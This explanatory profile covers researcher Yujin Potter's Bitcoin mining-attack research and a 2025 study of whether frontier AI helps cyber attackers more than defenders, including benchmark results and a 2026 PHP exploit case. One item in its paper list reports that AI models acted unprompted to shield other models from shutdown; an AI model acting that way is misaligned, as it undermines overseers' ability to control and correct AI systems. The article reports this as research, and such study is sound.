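# Yujin Potter on frontier AI's effects on cybersecurity and on democracy

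## Who is Yujin Potter, and what has she worked on?

Yujin Potter is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies the safety of artificial intelligence. She trained as a security researcher in South Korea. Her early papers, published under the name Yujin Kwon, are mostly about Bitcoin and other blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. Since 2024 she has worked mostly on AI. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) examines whether AI helps people who attack computer systems more than those who defend them, and *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tests whether language models lean politically and can sway voters. Dawn Song, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, co-authored both.

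"Frontier AI" means the most capable foundation models of the day and the agents that developers build on them. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that it can serve many purposes. The frontier moves quickly, and GPT-4, one of the models in the 2024 study, is no longer part of it.

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans steps and uses software tools to carry out a task. A chatbot can explain what is wrong with a piece of code, while an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can open the files and fix it. Researchers score and compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A good score on a benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that an agent will do as well on work outside the laboratory.

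### From KAIST to Berkeley

Potter earned her bachelor's degree and doctorate at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, according to a profile from ACTION, a US research institute for AI and cybersecurity where she served on the student advisory council. Her first papers date from 2016, and she wrote many of them with Yongdae Kim, a KAIST professor of electrical engineering. Her early work extended beyond cryptocurrency. Kim's publication list includes a 2017 paper she co-wrote about fooling the laser sensors of self-driving cars.

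Although other researchers may share either name, publication records show that Yujin Kwon and Yujin Potter are the same person. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, lists papers from 2016 to 2023 under *Yujin Kwon* and papers from 2024 on under *Yujin Potter*. Kwon, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) released *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?*, a study of cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady price, as a preprint. When a conference published it in 2024, the record listed Potter in Kwon's place as first author, followed by the same seven co-authors in the same order. The same change of name appears in the records of a study of online organizations that run on blockchains.

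She was at Berkeley by July 2023, when the stablecoin preprint listed it as her affiliation. She may have arrived earlier, because she and Song had posted the study of blockchain organizations that April. Their collaboration dates back to a 2019 paper from Potter's time at KAIST.

Her later positions are harder to date. According to her ACTION profile, she was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and a scholar with MATS, a program that trains people in AI safety research, and planned to move to the AI industry "this year". The profile is undated, but its photograph was uploaded to the site in February 2024. It is unclear whether she made the move, but in April 2026 Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) called her a Berkeley research scientist.

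### Attacks that pay

Potter's early blockchain work is mostly about cases where the software does what its designers intended but the rules still reward someone for cheating. The clearest example is an attack on Bitcoin that Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2017) named "fork after withholding" in *Be Selfish and Avoid Dilemmas*.

People called miners maintain Bitcoin's ledger, which has no central bookkeeper. Their computers race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the ledger and collects a reward, which was 12.5 bitcoins in May 2017. Miners can solve the puzzle only by trial and error, so a miner's chance of winning a round equals their share of the network's total computing power. A round lasts ten minutes on average, so a miner with a ten-thousandth of the power would win about once every ten weeks, and could easily wait much longer.

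Miners join pools to smooth out this luck. A pool's manager hands out work to the members, claims the reward whenever one of them finds a solution, and divides the money according to how much work each has done. To measure that work, the manager also has members send in partial solutions, which are answers to an easier version of the puzzle. Bitcoin pays nothing for partial solutions, so they serve only as proof of effort. A dishonest member can submit them, collect a share of the pool's income, and throw away every full solution. This older attack, called block withholding, cost a pool named Eligius 300 bitcoins in 2014.

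A miner can profit by joining a pool and withholding the winning blocks she finds there. Suppose she has 20 percent of the network's power and attacks a pool that also has 20 percent. Honest mining would win her about 200 blocks in 1,000 rounds. If she moves 12 percent of her machines into the pool and withholds the blocks they find, her other machines win about 180.3. That is a drop of less than 12 percent, because the withheld power no longer competes and everyone else's odds improve slightly. Her share of the pool's income adds about 22 blocks, for a total of roughly 202.3. She gains 1.14 percent, while the pool's honest members earn less than they should.

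The 2017 attack improves on this by having the attacker keep the full solution in reserve. If another member of the pool or the attacker's own honest machines win the round, she discards it as before. If an outsider wins, she immediately gives her solution to the pool manager, who broadcasts it. This creates a fork, in which two valid blocks compete for the same place in the ledger and only one can survive. If the pool's block survives, the pool collects the reward and the attacker gets a share; otherwise, she earns the same as she would have from block withholding.

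Kwon and colleagues put the attacker's expected reward per round, counted in blocks, as

R = (1 − τ)α / (1 − τα) + [β + cτα(1 − α − β)] / (1 − τα) × τα / (β + τα)

Here α is the attacker's share of the network's power, β is the pool's share without her, τ is the fraction of her own power that she sends into the pool, and c is the probability that her block wins a fork. The first term is her income from honest mining, and the second is her share of the pool's income. Setting c to zero gives ordinary block withholding, and R rises with c, so the new attack never pays less than the old one. For the miner in the example, using the best τ for each c, the gain grows from 1.14 percent when c is zero to 1.74 percent when she wins half the forks and 3.75 percent when she wins them all.

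The paper's headline figure, that the new attack earns 56 percent more than block withholding, compares the extra profit from the two attacks, not total income. It comes from a case in which a pool with 20 percent of the network's power attacks four other pools at once. The new attack raises that pool's income by at most 4.63 percent, against 2.96 percent with block withholding. At 2017 reward levels, such a pool would have earned about 360 bitcoins a day from honest mining. The new attack would have added up to 17, and block withholding about 11.

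More worryingly, the larger pool can profit when two pools use the new attack on each other. Earlier research had found that two pools that withhold blocks from each other both lose, as in the prisoner's dilemma, which gave pools a reason not to attack each other. Under the new attack, that reason can disappear. The victim pool also loses less when the attacker's block wins the fork, so its manager has a motive to broadcast a block that arrived suspiciously late.

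Potter and her co-authors checked their formulas against simulations of up to a billion rounds, and the results matched closely. This confirms the algebra, but not that anyone would carry out the attack, and the model assumes that no other kind of cheating happens at the same time. The researchers expected to see such attacks and found no practical defense. Redesigned puzzles that hide from miners whether they hold a full solution would stop the attack, but Bitcoin's participants did not want to adopt them.

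### Why power concentrates

The 2019 paper with Song, *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, applies the same reasoning to a whole system. A blockchain is permissionless if anyone can run a node, a computer that helps keep the ledger, without approval. The aim is that no small group controls the blockchain. Bitcoin was already far from that ideal, with five pools holding about 70 percent of its computing power, according to the 2017 paper.

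In the 2019 paper, full decentralization means that a large number of participants run nodes and all of them have equal power. The formal definition requires at least m participants and allows the richest to have at most 1 + ε times the power of the participant at the δ-th percentile. Full decentralization is the case where m is large and both ε and δ are zero.

If a system pays everyone at the same rate, those who start rich stay ahead. To close the gap, it has to pay small participants more per unit of power than large ones. But a system that never checks identities can't distinguish a hundred small participants from one large participant running a hundred nodes, so the large one can split its power across many nodes and collect the better rate on each.

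Running several nodes must therefore cost one participant more than it would cost several participants to run one each. The paper calls this extra expense a "Sybil cost", after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one party poses as many. With a positive Sybil cost and suitable rewards, a blockchain can reach full decentralization with probability 1. Without a positive Sybil cost, the probability of even approximate equality cannot be much above zero when the gap between rich and poor is large.

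The "impossibility" in the title applies only to systems with no Sybil cost. In 2019, nobody knew how to impose such a cost without a trusted authority to verify identities. Permissionless blockchains exist largely to avoid relying on such an authority, so it is hard for them to escape this condition.

Potter took the same approach at Berkeley. In the stablecoin paper, she and her coauthors modelled holders who choose whether to sell, redeem or keep their coins, and worked out when those choices hold the price at its one-dollar target. In the model, a coin with full reserves in ordinary money keeps its target price whatever the state of the economy. An "algorithmic" coin, which supports its price by issuing a second cryptocurrency, keeps it only when the economy is doing well. Potter and her coauthors compared the model with a year of daily prices for 22 stablecoins, and the prices broadly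 matched. Their main example of failure was TerraUSD, an algorithmic coin that collapsed in May 2022. Each redemption created more of the second currency and pushed its value down, which gave the remaining holders more reason to leave.

### The work on AI

Potter's AI papers began to appear in early 2024. The ACTION profile names game theory among her fields and says she is especially interested in safety problems that arise when several AI systems interact, a natural subject for someone who had spent years modeling miners and pools. The main AI papers, dated by first release except for the last, are these:

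- February 2024: *Evolving AI Collectives to Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, a position paper with Shiyang Lai as first author, on groups of AI models that interact with one another.
- October 2024: *From Experts to the Public*, with Tanusree Sharma as first author, on how to govern AI models that analyze politically sensitive videos.
- October 2024: *Hidden Persuaders*, by Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), the study of language models and voters.
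- March 2025: *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, with Jillian Fisher as first author, which proposes ways to approximate neutrality.
- March 2025: *MMDT*, a benchmark for the safety and trustworthiness of models that handle images as well as text. Potter is one of 25 authors.
- April 2025: *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, the study of attackers and defenders.
- 2026: *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, which reports that AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown although nobody had told them to, a finding that a replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, supports.

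Every paper dblp lists under either name has co-authors, so none of them can establish what Potter thinks on her own. Author order helps only a little. She is first of five on *Hidden Persuaders*, and dblp lists her second of six on the cybersecurity study, after Wenbo Guo. The study's forecast that AI will help attackers before it helps defenders is therefore the judgment of six people, and nothing in the record shows how much of it came from her.

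The clearest public statement from Potter alone is about the 2026 paper. Axios reported that when some critics objected that the study treated AI models too much like people, Potter replied on X that "we never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation" and said that the name described an outcome. She was still explaining a joint paper, though, and wrote "we".

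## What did the 2025 study find that AI does for attackers and defenders?

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published research, incident reports and benchmark scores. It found that criminals were already using AI to deceive people on a large scale, but most AI-driven attacks on software had appeared only in research. It also found that AI was helping defenders test their systems and detect attacks, but helping them much less with repairing flaws. Models have improved quickly since then, and newer results have made several of the findings about attacks out of date.

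### Three versions of one paper

The authors released the paper in April 2025 and revised it heavily that autumn. The April version reviews existing work. Its authors were at UC Santa Barbara, Berkeley and Stanford, and Guo and Potter contributed equally. In October, Potter replaced Guo as first author, co-authors from Google joined, and the team added a survey of experts. In November, the team added its own tests of AI agents. US experts later cited the paper as "Potter et al. 2025" in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026).

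### How the study measured AI's effect

The study is about marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what attackers could do without it. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write a phishing email, a message that tricks people into giving away passwords or money, the marginal risk is small if they could have written an equally good one just as quickly themselves.

To see where AI makes a difference, Potter and co-authors divided attacks on computer systems into the seven stages of the cyber kill chain, a standard security framework. An attacker scouts the target, prepares an attack, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs malicious software, takes remote control and pursues a goal such as stealing data. The researchers put human-targeted attacks, which deceive or manipulate people, in a separate group. They divided defense into five stages: testing systems in advance, detecting attacks, working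 out what went wrong, developing a fix, and deploying it.

They began with more than 500 papers and selected 183. For each stage, they looked for evidence that AI had made a difference and rated it on a four-level scale. From lowest to highest, the levels are "no demonstrated effect", effects shown only in research papers, early real-world cases, and large-scale real-world use.

This scale tracks how far a use of AI has spread, not how much harm it does. It also depends on what people disclose. Unlike researchers, criminals usually don't publish their attacks, so the review could easily have missed criminal uses of AI. It could also have missed a company that quietly used AI to install its own security updates.

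A single technique can also raise the rating of a whole stage. In April the authors rated the remote control stage as "demonstrated in the real world", although they had found real-world reports only for the theft of login details. Most of the other techniques in that stage existed only in research papers. Their ratings can therefore look more alarming than their summary, where they place most AI attacks on software in the research phase.

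### Attacks on people came first

Human-targeted attacks received the top rating. In Hong Kong, fraudsters used a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person, to pose as a company's chief financial officer on a video call and stole $25 million. Underground sellers offered FraudGPT, a chatbot made for criminals, for $200 a month. Studies from 2023 to mid-2024 found AI-written phishing less effective than phishing written by people, but more recent research found that automated AI phishing could match human experts.

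The phishing experiments are the strongest evidence because they compare AI with people doing the same job. If AI can match an expert, criminals no longer need to hire one or spend hours on each message.

The figures on rising attacks are weaker evidence. Potter and co-authors cited a 135 percent increase in advanced social engineering, the use of deception to get past security, in January and February 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, and a 260 percent rise in voice phishing between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023. Neither figure shows that AI caused the increase. Attack counts can also rise because criminals are better organized, victims report more, or security companies get better at spotting fraud. Measuring marginal risk would require estimating how many of these attacks would have happened without AI, which can't be done from the counts.

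Some of the evidence on software attacks has the same problem, and it comes from companies that sell protection. One of them, CrowdStrike, reported a 110 percent rise in attacks tailored to cloud services and a 75 percent rise in intrusions. The authors linked both increases to AI, but you can't tell from the total number of intrusions how many involved AI.

Two hacking groups, Forest Blizzard and Salmon Typhoon, had clearly used language models for research before real attacks. In the laboratory, several kinds of AI-generated malware evaded detection more than 70 percent of the time, but the AI-generated malware reported from real attacks was mostly simple. AI agents could exploit some real software flaws in experiments, but public reports of criminals using them this way were rare.

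The final stage of the kill chain, where attackers achieve their goal, received the top rating even though earlier stages did not. The authors explained that most incident reports describe the damage and leave out the steps that led to it. AI had played some part in many harmful attacks, but because of these gaps it was often impossible to tell what part.

### Help with finding flaws, less with fixing them

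In defense, Potter and co-authors found the most progress in testing and detection. Google researchers had reported that an AI agent found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. For detecting intrusions, models that learned directly from raw network traffic beat older ones that relied on hand-chosen features. Results were more mixed for finding flaws in code, where AI did not always beat conventional analysis tools and struggled with flaws that involved several files.

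There was less progress in the later stages. Researchers had built systems that write security patches, and one system in AIxCC, a US government competition, had patched a real bug in SQLite. But the authors found no work on using AI to deploy fixes. This was a serious gap, because a patch doesn't protect a machine until it is installed.

Defenses for people also lagged. One company built a chatbot with a grandmother's voice to waste phone scammers' time, but researchers who tested GPT-4 on fake images found that it couldn't detect them reliably. Most proposed defenses against deepfakes and fake social media accounts dealt with older kinds of attack, not the more sophisticated ones that frontier AI makes possible.

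AI might eventually help defenders more through formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program has certain properties. Writing these proofs by hand is very slow. The proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts tens of person-years, and any change to the software can mean rewriting them. Researchers had begun using language models to write parts of such proofs.

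### What the benchmark scores meant

The authors also collected results from 34 benchmarks. Many tested finding and exploiting flaws, but very few tested what an attacker does after getting in. Outside researchers had found that several tasks in InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, were broken or impossible to solve.

The highest attack score came from *BountyBench* (2025), which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to report. It measures whether agents can detect, exploit and patch a flaw, with up to three attempts at each task. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5 percent of the flaws. OpenAI's Codex CLI had the best patching score, 90 percent, with both the o3 and o4-mini models, though Potter and co-authors gave the figure as over 90 percent. The best detection score was only 12.5 percent.

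Taken alone, these results look rather good for defenders. In Stanford CRFM's May 2025 announcement, *BountyBench*, Codex CLI patched 90 percent of the flaws and exploited 32.5 percent, while Claude Code patched 87.5 percent and exploited 57.5 percent. Both are designed to write and repair code, which probably helped with patching. The agents the researchers built were more evenly balanced between patching and exploiting.

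Yet models fixed fewer than 30 percent of the flaws in SecCodePLT, another benchmark in the study. In *SecCodePLT*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe generating many variations of hand-checked examples and running the code to judge the answers. BountyBench's tasks came from individual bug reports, and its top scores came from coding agents that had up to three tries. The two patching scores therefore reflect different flaws, systems and tests of success. Without a trial of the same agents on both benchmarks, it's hard to say how much each difference contributes to the gap.

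The strictness of the test alone can greatly change how reliable an agent appears, as a newer benchmark shows. Vaughan (2026) reports that on *PatchBench*, Codex with the GPT-5.6 Sol model blocked the known attack in 97.2 percent of cases. Only 59.2 percent of its fixes passed the full set of checks, which also tested, among other things, whether the repaired program still produced correct results.

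The third main result, from *CyberGym* (2025), was much lower. Agents received information about a known flaw in real software and had to reproduce the flaw. The best combination without extended reasoning, the OpenHands agent running Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded 17.9 percent of the time. During the research, however, agents discovered 35 zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

Much of this evidence came from the study's own authors. Guo, Song and Zhun Wang, three of the six original authors, also worked on SecCodePLT, and Song presented BountyBench as her group's work in a talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*. The benchmarks are therefore not a fully independent check on the study's conclusions, though this overlap doesn't make the scores wrong, and it gave the authors close knowledge of the tests.

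In November the team tested widely used agents and found them poor at planning flexible workflows and at using specialist security tools. Both weaknesses are a particular problem for defense. To find the cause of a crash, for example, an analyst may have to use several tools to trace data backward through a program, choosing each step based on what the last one revealed.

### What newer models have changed

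CyberGym scores rose more than fourfold in less than a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent in April 2026, up from 66.6 percent for the company's earlier Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* recounts that in June OpenAI reported 85.6 percent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialized for security work. CyberGym's 2025 scores are now useful mainly for showing how quickly models have improved.

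Researchers responded with harder tests. *ExploitGym* (2026), by Zhun Wang and others, tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. This is harder than reproducing the flaw, because a crash doesn't by itself give an attacker control. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5 percent in June, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 42.4 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Models sometimes succeeded even with common software defenses on. However, the ExploitGym researchers ran their models with safeguards off, so their results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

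High scores on older flaws can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, another test of turning flaws into attacks, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, gives a useful comparison because its tests used real systems without planted flaws. Astra solved 39 percent of Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

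Benchmarks usually test a model working alone, so they show little about how much it helps a person. A 2026 study by the research institute RAND, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, comes closer to measuring marginal risk. RAND gave people capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking puzzles with a hidden answer. It reported that the harder puzzles were very difficult even for technical users who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. By 2026, people with no security expertise could solve all of them in under an hour, provided they could install Claude Code.

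This is strong evidence that agents have lowered the skill needed for some attacks. But a puzzle is easier than a real target because it has a known solution and no one defending it. RAND also cautioned that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

The finding that AI attacks on software were mostly confined to research has also weakened. According to Bitdefender's *Frontier AI and the Changing Dynamics of Cybersecurity*, AI agents took more than 17,000 actions in less than five days during an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found and exploited several flaws, including at least one zero-day. The incident shows that agents can carry out such attacks outside the laboratory, though one case can't establish how common they are.

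Planning has improved too, at least for attacks. In 2026 a Claude Mythos model completed all of the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The planning problems the team found in November 2025 therefore probably no longer hold back the best models when they attack. The simulation results don't show whether the models now handle specialist defensive tools well.

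The findings about repair have held up better. Researchers at the security company 1Password had two frontier models write 6,080 patches for six known flaws, and more than half did not fully fix the problem, according to EnGenious' *Your AI Agent Says the Vulnerability Is Fixed* (2026). Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026) also describes AI speeding up the discovery of flaws while repairs lag behind.

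The April version is most clearly out of date on cryptography. Potter and co-authors left out cryptographic attacks, such as finding flaws in protocols, because these were "currently beyond AI's capabilities", though they added that AI might become useful for them later. Models have since begun to solve tasks of this kind. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes an expert-level test in which a model must find a flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme and forge signatures. Until recently, tasks like this were at the limit of what models could do.

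## Why do Potter and co-authors expect attackers to gain first?

Potter and co-authors predict that frontier AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but that the gap will then narrow. They base this on a survey of experts and on an argument about how the two sides work. The survey was small, so the argument matters more. The strongest part of the argument is that fixes take time to reach the machines that need them.

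### What the experts expected

The team ran the survey between April and July 2025. They emailed it to colleagues in universities and companies who worked on both AI and security, and asked them to pass it on. This method, called snowball sampling, can reach hard-to-find specialists, but it can also fill a sample with people who know each other and think alike. Of the 129 people who opened the survey, 34 finished it, and no question got more than 46 answers.

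Of the 43 respondents who said how long they had worked in cybersecurity, 14 had more than ten years of experience and 22 had three years or less. Thirty-three respondents described themselves as experts on language models and agents or very familiar with them.

The main question was whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI over the next two, five and ten years. A score of 0 meant that only attackers would benefit, 50 that both would benefit equally, and 100 that only defenders would. Thirty-five people answered for each period.

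| Period | Mean score | Standard deviation | Attackers' advantage, as published | Approximate 95% range for the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 34.2 | 25.3 | 31.7% | 26 to 43 |
| 5 years | 43.6 | 21.2 | 12.8% | 36 to 51 |
| 10 years | 49.8 | 26.0 | 0.46% | 41 to 59 |

The published percentages show how far each mean falls from parity toward the attackers' end of the scale. The two-year mean is 15.8 points below parity at 50, or 31.6 percent of the way to that end. The published figure is 31.7 percent, presumably calculated from the unrounded mean. It doesn't mean that attacks will rise by 31.7 percent or that attackers will succeed that much more often.

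The last column shows roughly how much each mean could vary by chance. Each range extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents, and for the two-year mean it is 4.3 points. The whole two-year range is below 50, so the tilt toward attackers is probably not due to chance in who answered. The five-year range just includes 50, so an even balance by then is still possible. Both ranges are too narrow, because the calculation assumes a random sample of experts, which the survey didn't have.

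The standard deviation of the ten-year answers shows that the experts disagreed widely. If people picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random, the mean would be about 50 and the standard deviation about 29, which is close to what the survey found. The ten-year result is therefore better evidence that the experts didn't know than that they expected the two sides to end up level.

About 29 percent of respondents, roughly ten people, expected defenders to gain more even in the next two years. One argued that AI could "democratize the easier side of security". On this view, most attacks exploit basic failures such as missed updates and bad settings, and AI could make it easy for everyone to fix them.

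Respondents mostly saw an advantage for attackers in the other questions too. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's current help at 3.2 for attacking computer systems and 2.7 for defending them. The gap was wider for attacks on people, at 3.7 for attack and 2.4 for defense. They also expected AI to carry out attacks on its own sooner than defensive work, and thought that, of the five stages of defense, installing fixes would benefit least. These results match the team's reading of the literature, but they are weak independent confirmation because the sample began with the researchers' own colleagues, many of whom had probably read the same papers.

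### Tools that serve both sides

Potter and co-authors start from what they call equivalence classes, each of which pairs a defensive capability with the attack it also makes possible. For example, a program that finds flaws in a company's own code can find them in somebody else's. An agent that configures machines and installs updates automatically could install malware instead. Progress in defensive AI therefore also helps any attackers who can get the tools.

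This alone doesn't favor attackers, because a shared tool helps both sides. Attack tools also help defenders, since companies pay people to test their systems by attacking them, and a better tool makes for better testing. The advantage depends on how quickly each side can act on what the tool finds.

Suppose both sides learn of a flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 10 days to build a working attack, and the defender needs 60 days to write, test and install a fix, so the system is exposed for 50 days. If AI halves both times, the exposure falls to 25 days, which helps the defender. But if AI cuts the attacker's time to 1 day and the defender's only to 55, the exposure grows to 54 days. Equivalence classes give attackers an advantage only when something else holds defenders back.

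It also matters who uses the tool first. Developers can scan their own code before they release it, when attackers have no access to it. But Potter and co-authors hypothesize that AI's randomness could lead attackers and defenders to find different flaws in the same software. Defenders could then fix everything they found and still miss the flaws that attackers were using. Potter and co-authors list this among their open research questions.

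### Where attackers have the edge

Potter and co-authors expect attackers to gain first because of differences between the two sides, which they call asymmetries. One is that failure does more harm to defenders. An attacker whose tool fails can usually adjust it and try again. A defender who misses an attack may lose data, and one who acts on false alarms may lock out legitimate users. An automatic patch can break the system it was supposed to protect, so people have to check it first. Attackers can therefore use unreliable AI earlier than defenders can.

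Defenders get several chances to stop an attack that has many stages. Potter and co-authors repeat what security researchers often say, that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to stop everything, but this is too simple for such attacks. An intruder who escapes notice 90 percent of the time at each of the seven stages of the cyber kill chain would get through all seven only 48 percent of the time, assuming the stages are independent. Layered defenses take advantage of these repeated chances, and Potter and co-authors count them among the things that could shift the balance back toward defenders.

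The asymmetry in remediation is harder to counter. After developers write a fix, each organization has to test it, resolve conflicts with its other software, install it on every affected machine and check that it worked. Older systems take longer, and some never get the fix. Attackers can watch for new patches and attack machines that don't have them yet. If AI speeds up the discovery of flaws while repair stays slow, the backlog of unfixed flaws will grow.

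Attackers also care more about scale, while defenders care more about reliability. An attack tool that works 1 percent of the time breaks into 1,000 systems out of 100,000, which could be very profitable. A defensive tool that works 99 percent of the time still leaves 1,000 of them exposed, which may be unacceptable. Defenders need to know why a tool flagged a program and when it is likely to be wrong, and current models are bad at providing this information.

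Survey respondents added that attackers can profit directly from a break-in, while defenders pay for protection that brings little immediate return and may interfere with other work.

These asymmetries are all older than frontier AI. The argument that AI will widen the gap also depends on AI speeding up attacks more than defense. In 2025 that was plausible partly because models made many mistakes, which attackers could tolerate and defenders couldn't. More reliable models would weaken that part of the argument, but they would do less about slow deployment, which also depends on budgets, old equipment and people's willingness to interrupt a working system.

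### How defenders could catch up

The authors give several reasons to expect the gap to narrow. Large organizations have more computing power and expertise than most attackers. AI developers can give defenders early access to new models. Defenders can also have AI write and check patches instead of writing them by hand. As they find and fix more flaws, the remaining ones should become harder to find, until many attacks cost more than they bring in. Formal verification and safer programming languages could rule out some kinds of flaw. Better laws and policing could make the consequences of getting caught more serious.

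Much of this depends on flaws becoming scarce. Repairs remove flaws from existing software, but developers keep writing new software, and the authors' own review found that AI models often write insecure code. The authors also leave open whether AI will reach a point where new flaws are too expensive to find.

Defenders are also unlikely to all catch up at the same time. A large technology company can afford specialists and computing power that a small hospital can't, and Potter and co-authors expect poorly funded defenders to struggle to use AI for repair. A single score for the whole world, like the one in their survey, doesn't show this difference.

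### What the researchers recommended

Potter and co-authors grouped their recommendations under five aims:

- Measure the risk better, using benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, run in realistic environments and test how much AI helps human attackers.
- Strengthen defenses with agents that can use specialist security tools, check their own patches and help install them.
- Secure AI agents themselves, by monitoring them and limiting what they can access.
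- Have AI developers test models more thoroughly before release, disclose more about them, and give established defenders access to advanced capabilities before attackers get them.
- Protect people through better security education and through defenses against AI-driven fraud and fake accounts.

Researchers have worked toward the first aim with ExploitGym and RAND's 2026 study of novices. These weren't necessarily responses to the recommendations, although ExploitGym shares an author with the cybersecurity study. Much work remains, as in 2026 the National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities or tracking how they change.

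Testing has also moved beyond practice puzzles to real systems, as in Irregular's trials of GPT-6 Astra. Repair has advanced less. Many patches in 1Password's 2026 experiment were incomplete, which suggests that the agents the authors wanted, ones that reliably check their own work, are not yet standard.

Early access already existed in a limited form when Potter and co-authors recommended it. They cite an OpenAI program for safety researchers. They acknowledge that it's hard to decide who counts as an established defender. A strict definition would exclude many small organizations, but a loose one could let attackers in. The National Academies judged that controlling access to advanced models may gain time but is unlikely to work for long, because the technology spreads so quickly. The value of early access therefore depends on how many systems defenders can fix before attackers get comparable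 models.

### What others have concluded

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them do more work and respond to attacks in real time. CNAS probably disagrees with Potter and co-authors in large part because it looked back over AI in general, including older automated tools, while they studied only frontier AI. CNAS also warned that newer systems could reverse the pattern.

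CNAS gives a reason that Potter and co-authors don't. The most capable AI systems need a lot of computing power each time they run, so a defender may not be able to afford to use them on every system it protects, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. If so, large organizations' greater resources will help them less than Potter and co-authors hope. CNAS shares their concern about reliability, and adds that automating an attack from start to finish would make cyberattacks more useful in war. But it doesn't think the outcome is fixed, because research and policy can influence which side benefits.

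The National Academies came closer to the 2025 forecast. Their experts expected attackers to gain in the near term and thought defenders could gain later, given sustained investment and coordination. They also give a similar explanation, that AI can shorten the time needed for scouting, finding flaws and deceiving people, while installing patches and coordinating a response still require care and cooperation between teams. They cite Potter and co-authors on a different point, that AI could make defense faster and more consistent, so the citation doesn't endorse the forecast.

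In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 national security experts. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 57 percent said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. That is a fairly slim majority, since chance alone could move the figure by about nine points either way. More than eight in ten also said AI would very likely improve every defensive capability they were asked about. Both findings can hold, because AI can help defenders a great deal and still help attackers more. IST concluded that "the bottleneck is deploying cyber defense at scale, not the technology itself."

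Three groups of experts have warned of a near-term advantage for attackers, CNAS most cautiously. But none measured the balance between attackers and defenders directly, and CNAS and the National Academies both start from the same asymmetry as Potter and co-authors. Their agreement shows that specialists widely accept the argument, but not that it's right.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A real case from October 2026 is PHP2Shell, a pair of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help develop working attacks and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The foundation spent months preparing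 to get fixes to the largest web hosts first, then released them publicly on October 21.

Whittaker judged that the secrecy largely held until then. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on October 17, four days before the public fixes. Whittaker thought that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws with AI, this would be an example of an equivalence class, but nobody has shown that they did.

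Riley (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that attempts soon reached the millions. Far fewer seem to have succeeded. On October 27, Alspach (2026) wrote in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed real attacks, but that the mass exploitation people feared did not appear to have happened.

The next day, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported a more serious breach, citing findings by Dream, an Israeli security company. A suspected China-linked attacker had taken full control of 25 servers in four countries, including three in a US government-affiliated environment. The attacker had picked out 240 targets, so it succeeded against about one in ten. That rate would be terrible for a defensive tool, but it was enough to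 get the attacker into a sensitive network.

Dream found Claude Code installed on the attacker's infrastructure, and thought the style of nearly 40 scripts also pointed to AI. This is good evidence that the attacker used AI. But even in a case this well documented, the marginal risk from AI is unknown, because a skilled group might have managed the same attack without it, only more slowly.

The defense went better than the 2025 argument might lead you to expect. Whittaker says the early distribution of fixes probably prevented many break-ins. As Potter and co-authors recommend, defenders got a head start and used it, although they had early access to patches rather than to AI models. They were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit, which probably held back most attackers. It's difficult to separate that from the effect of the early fixes.

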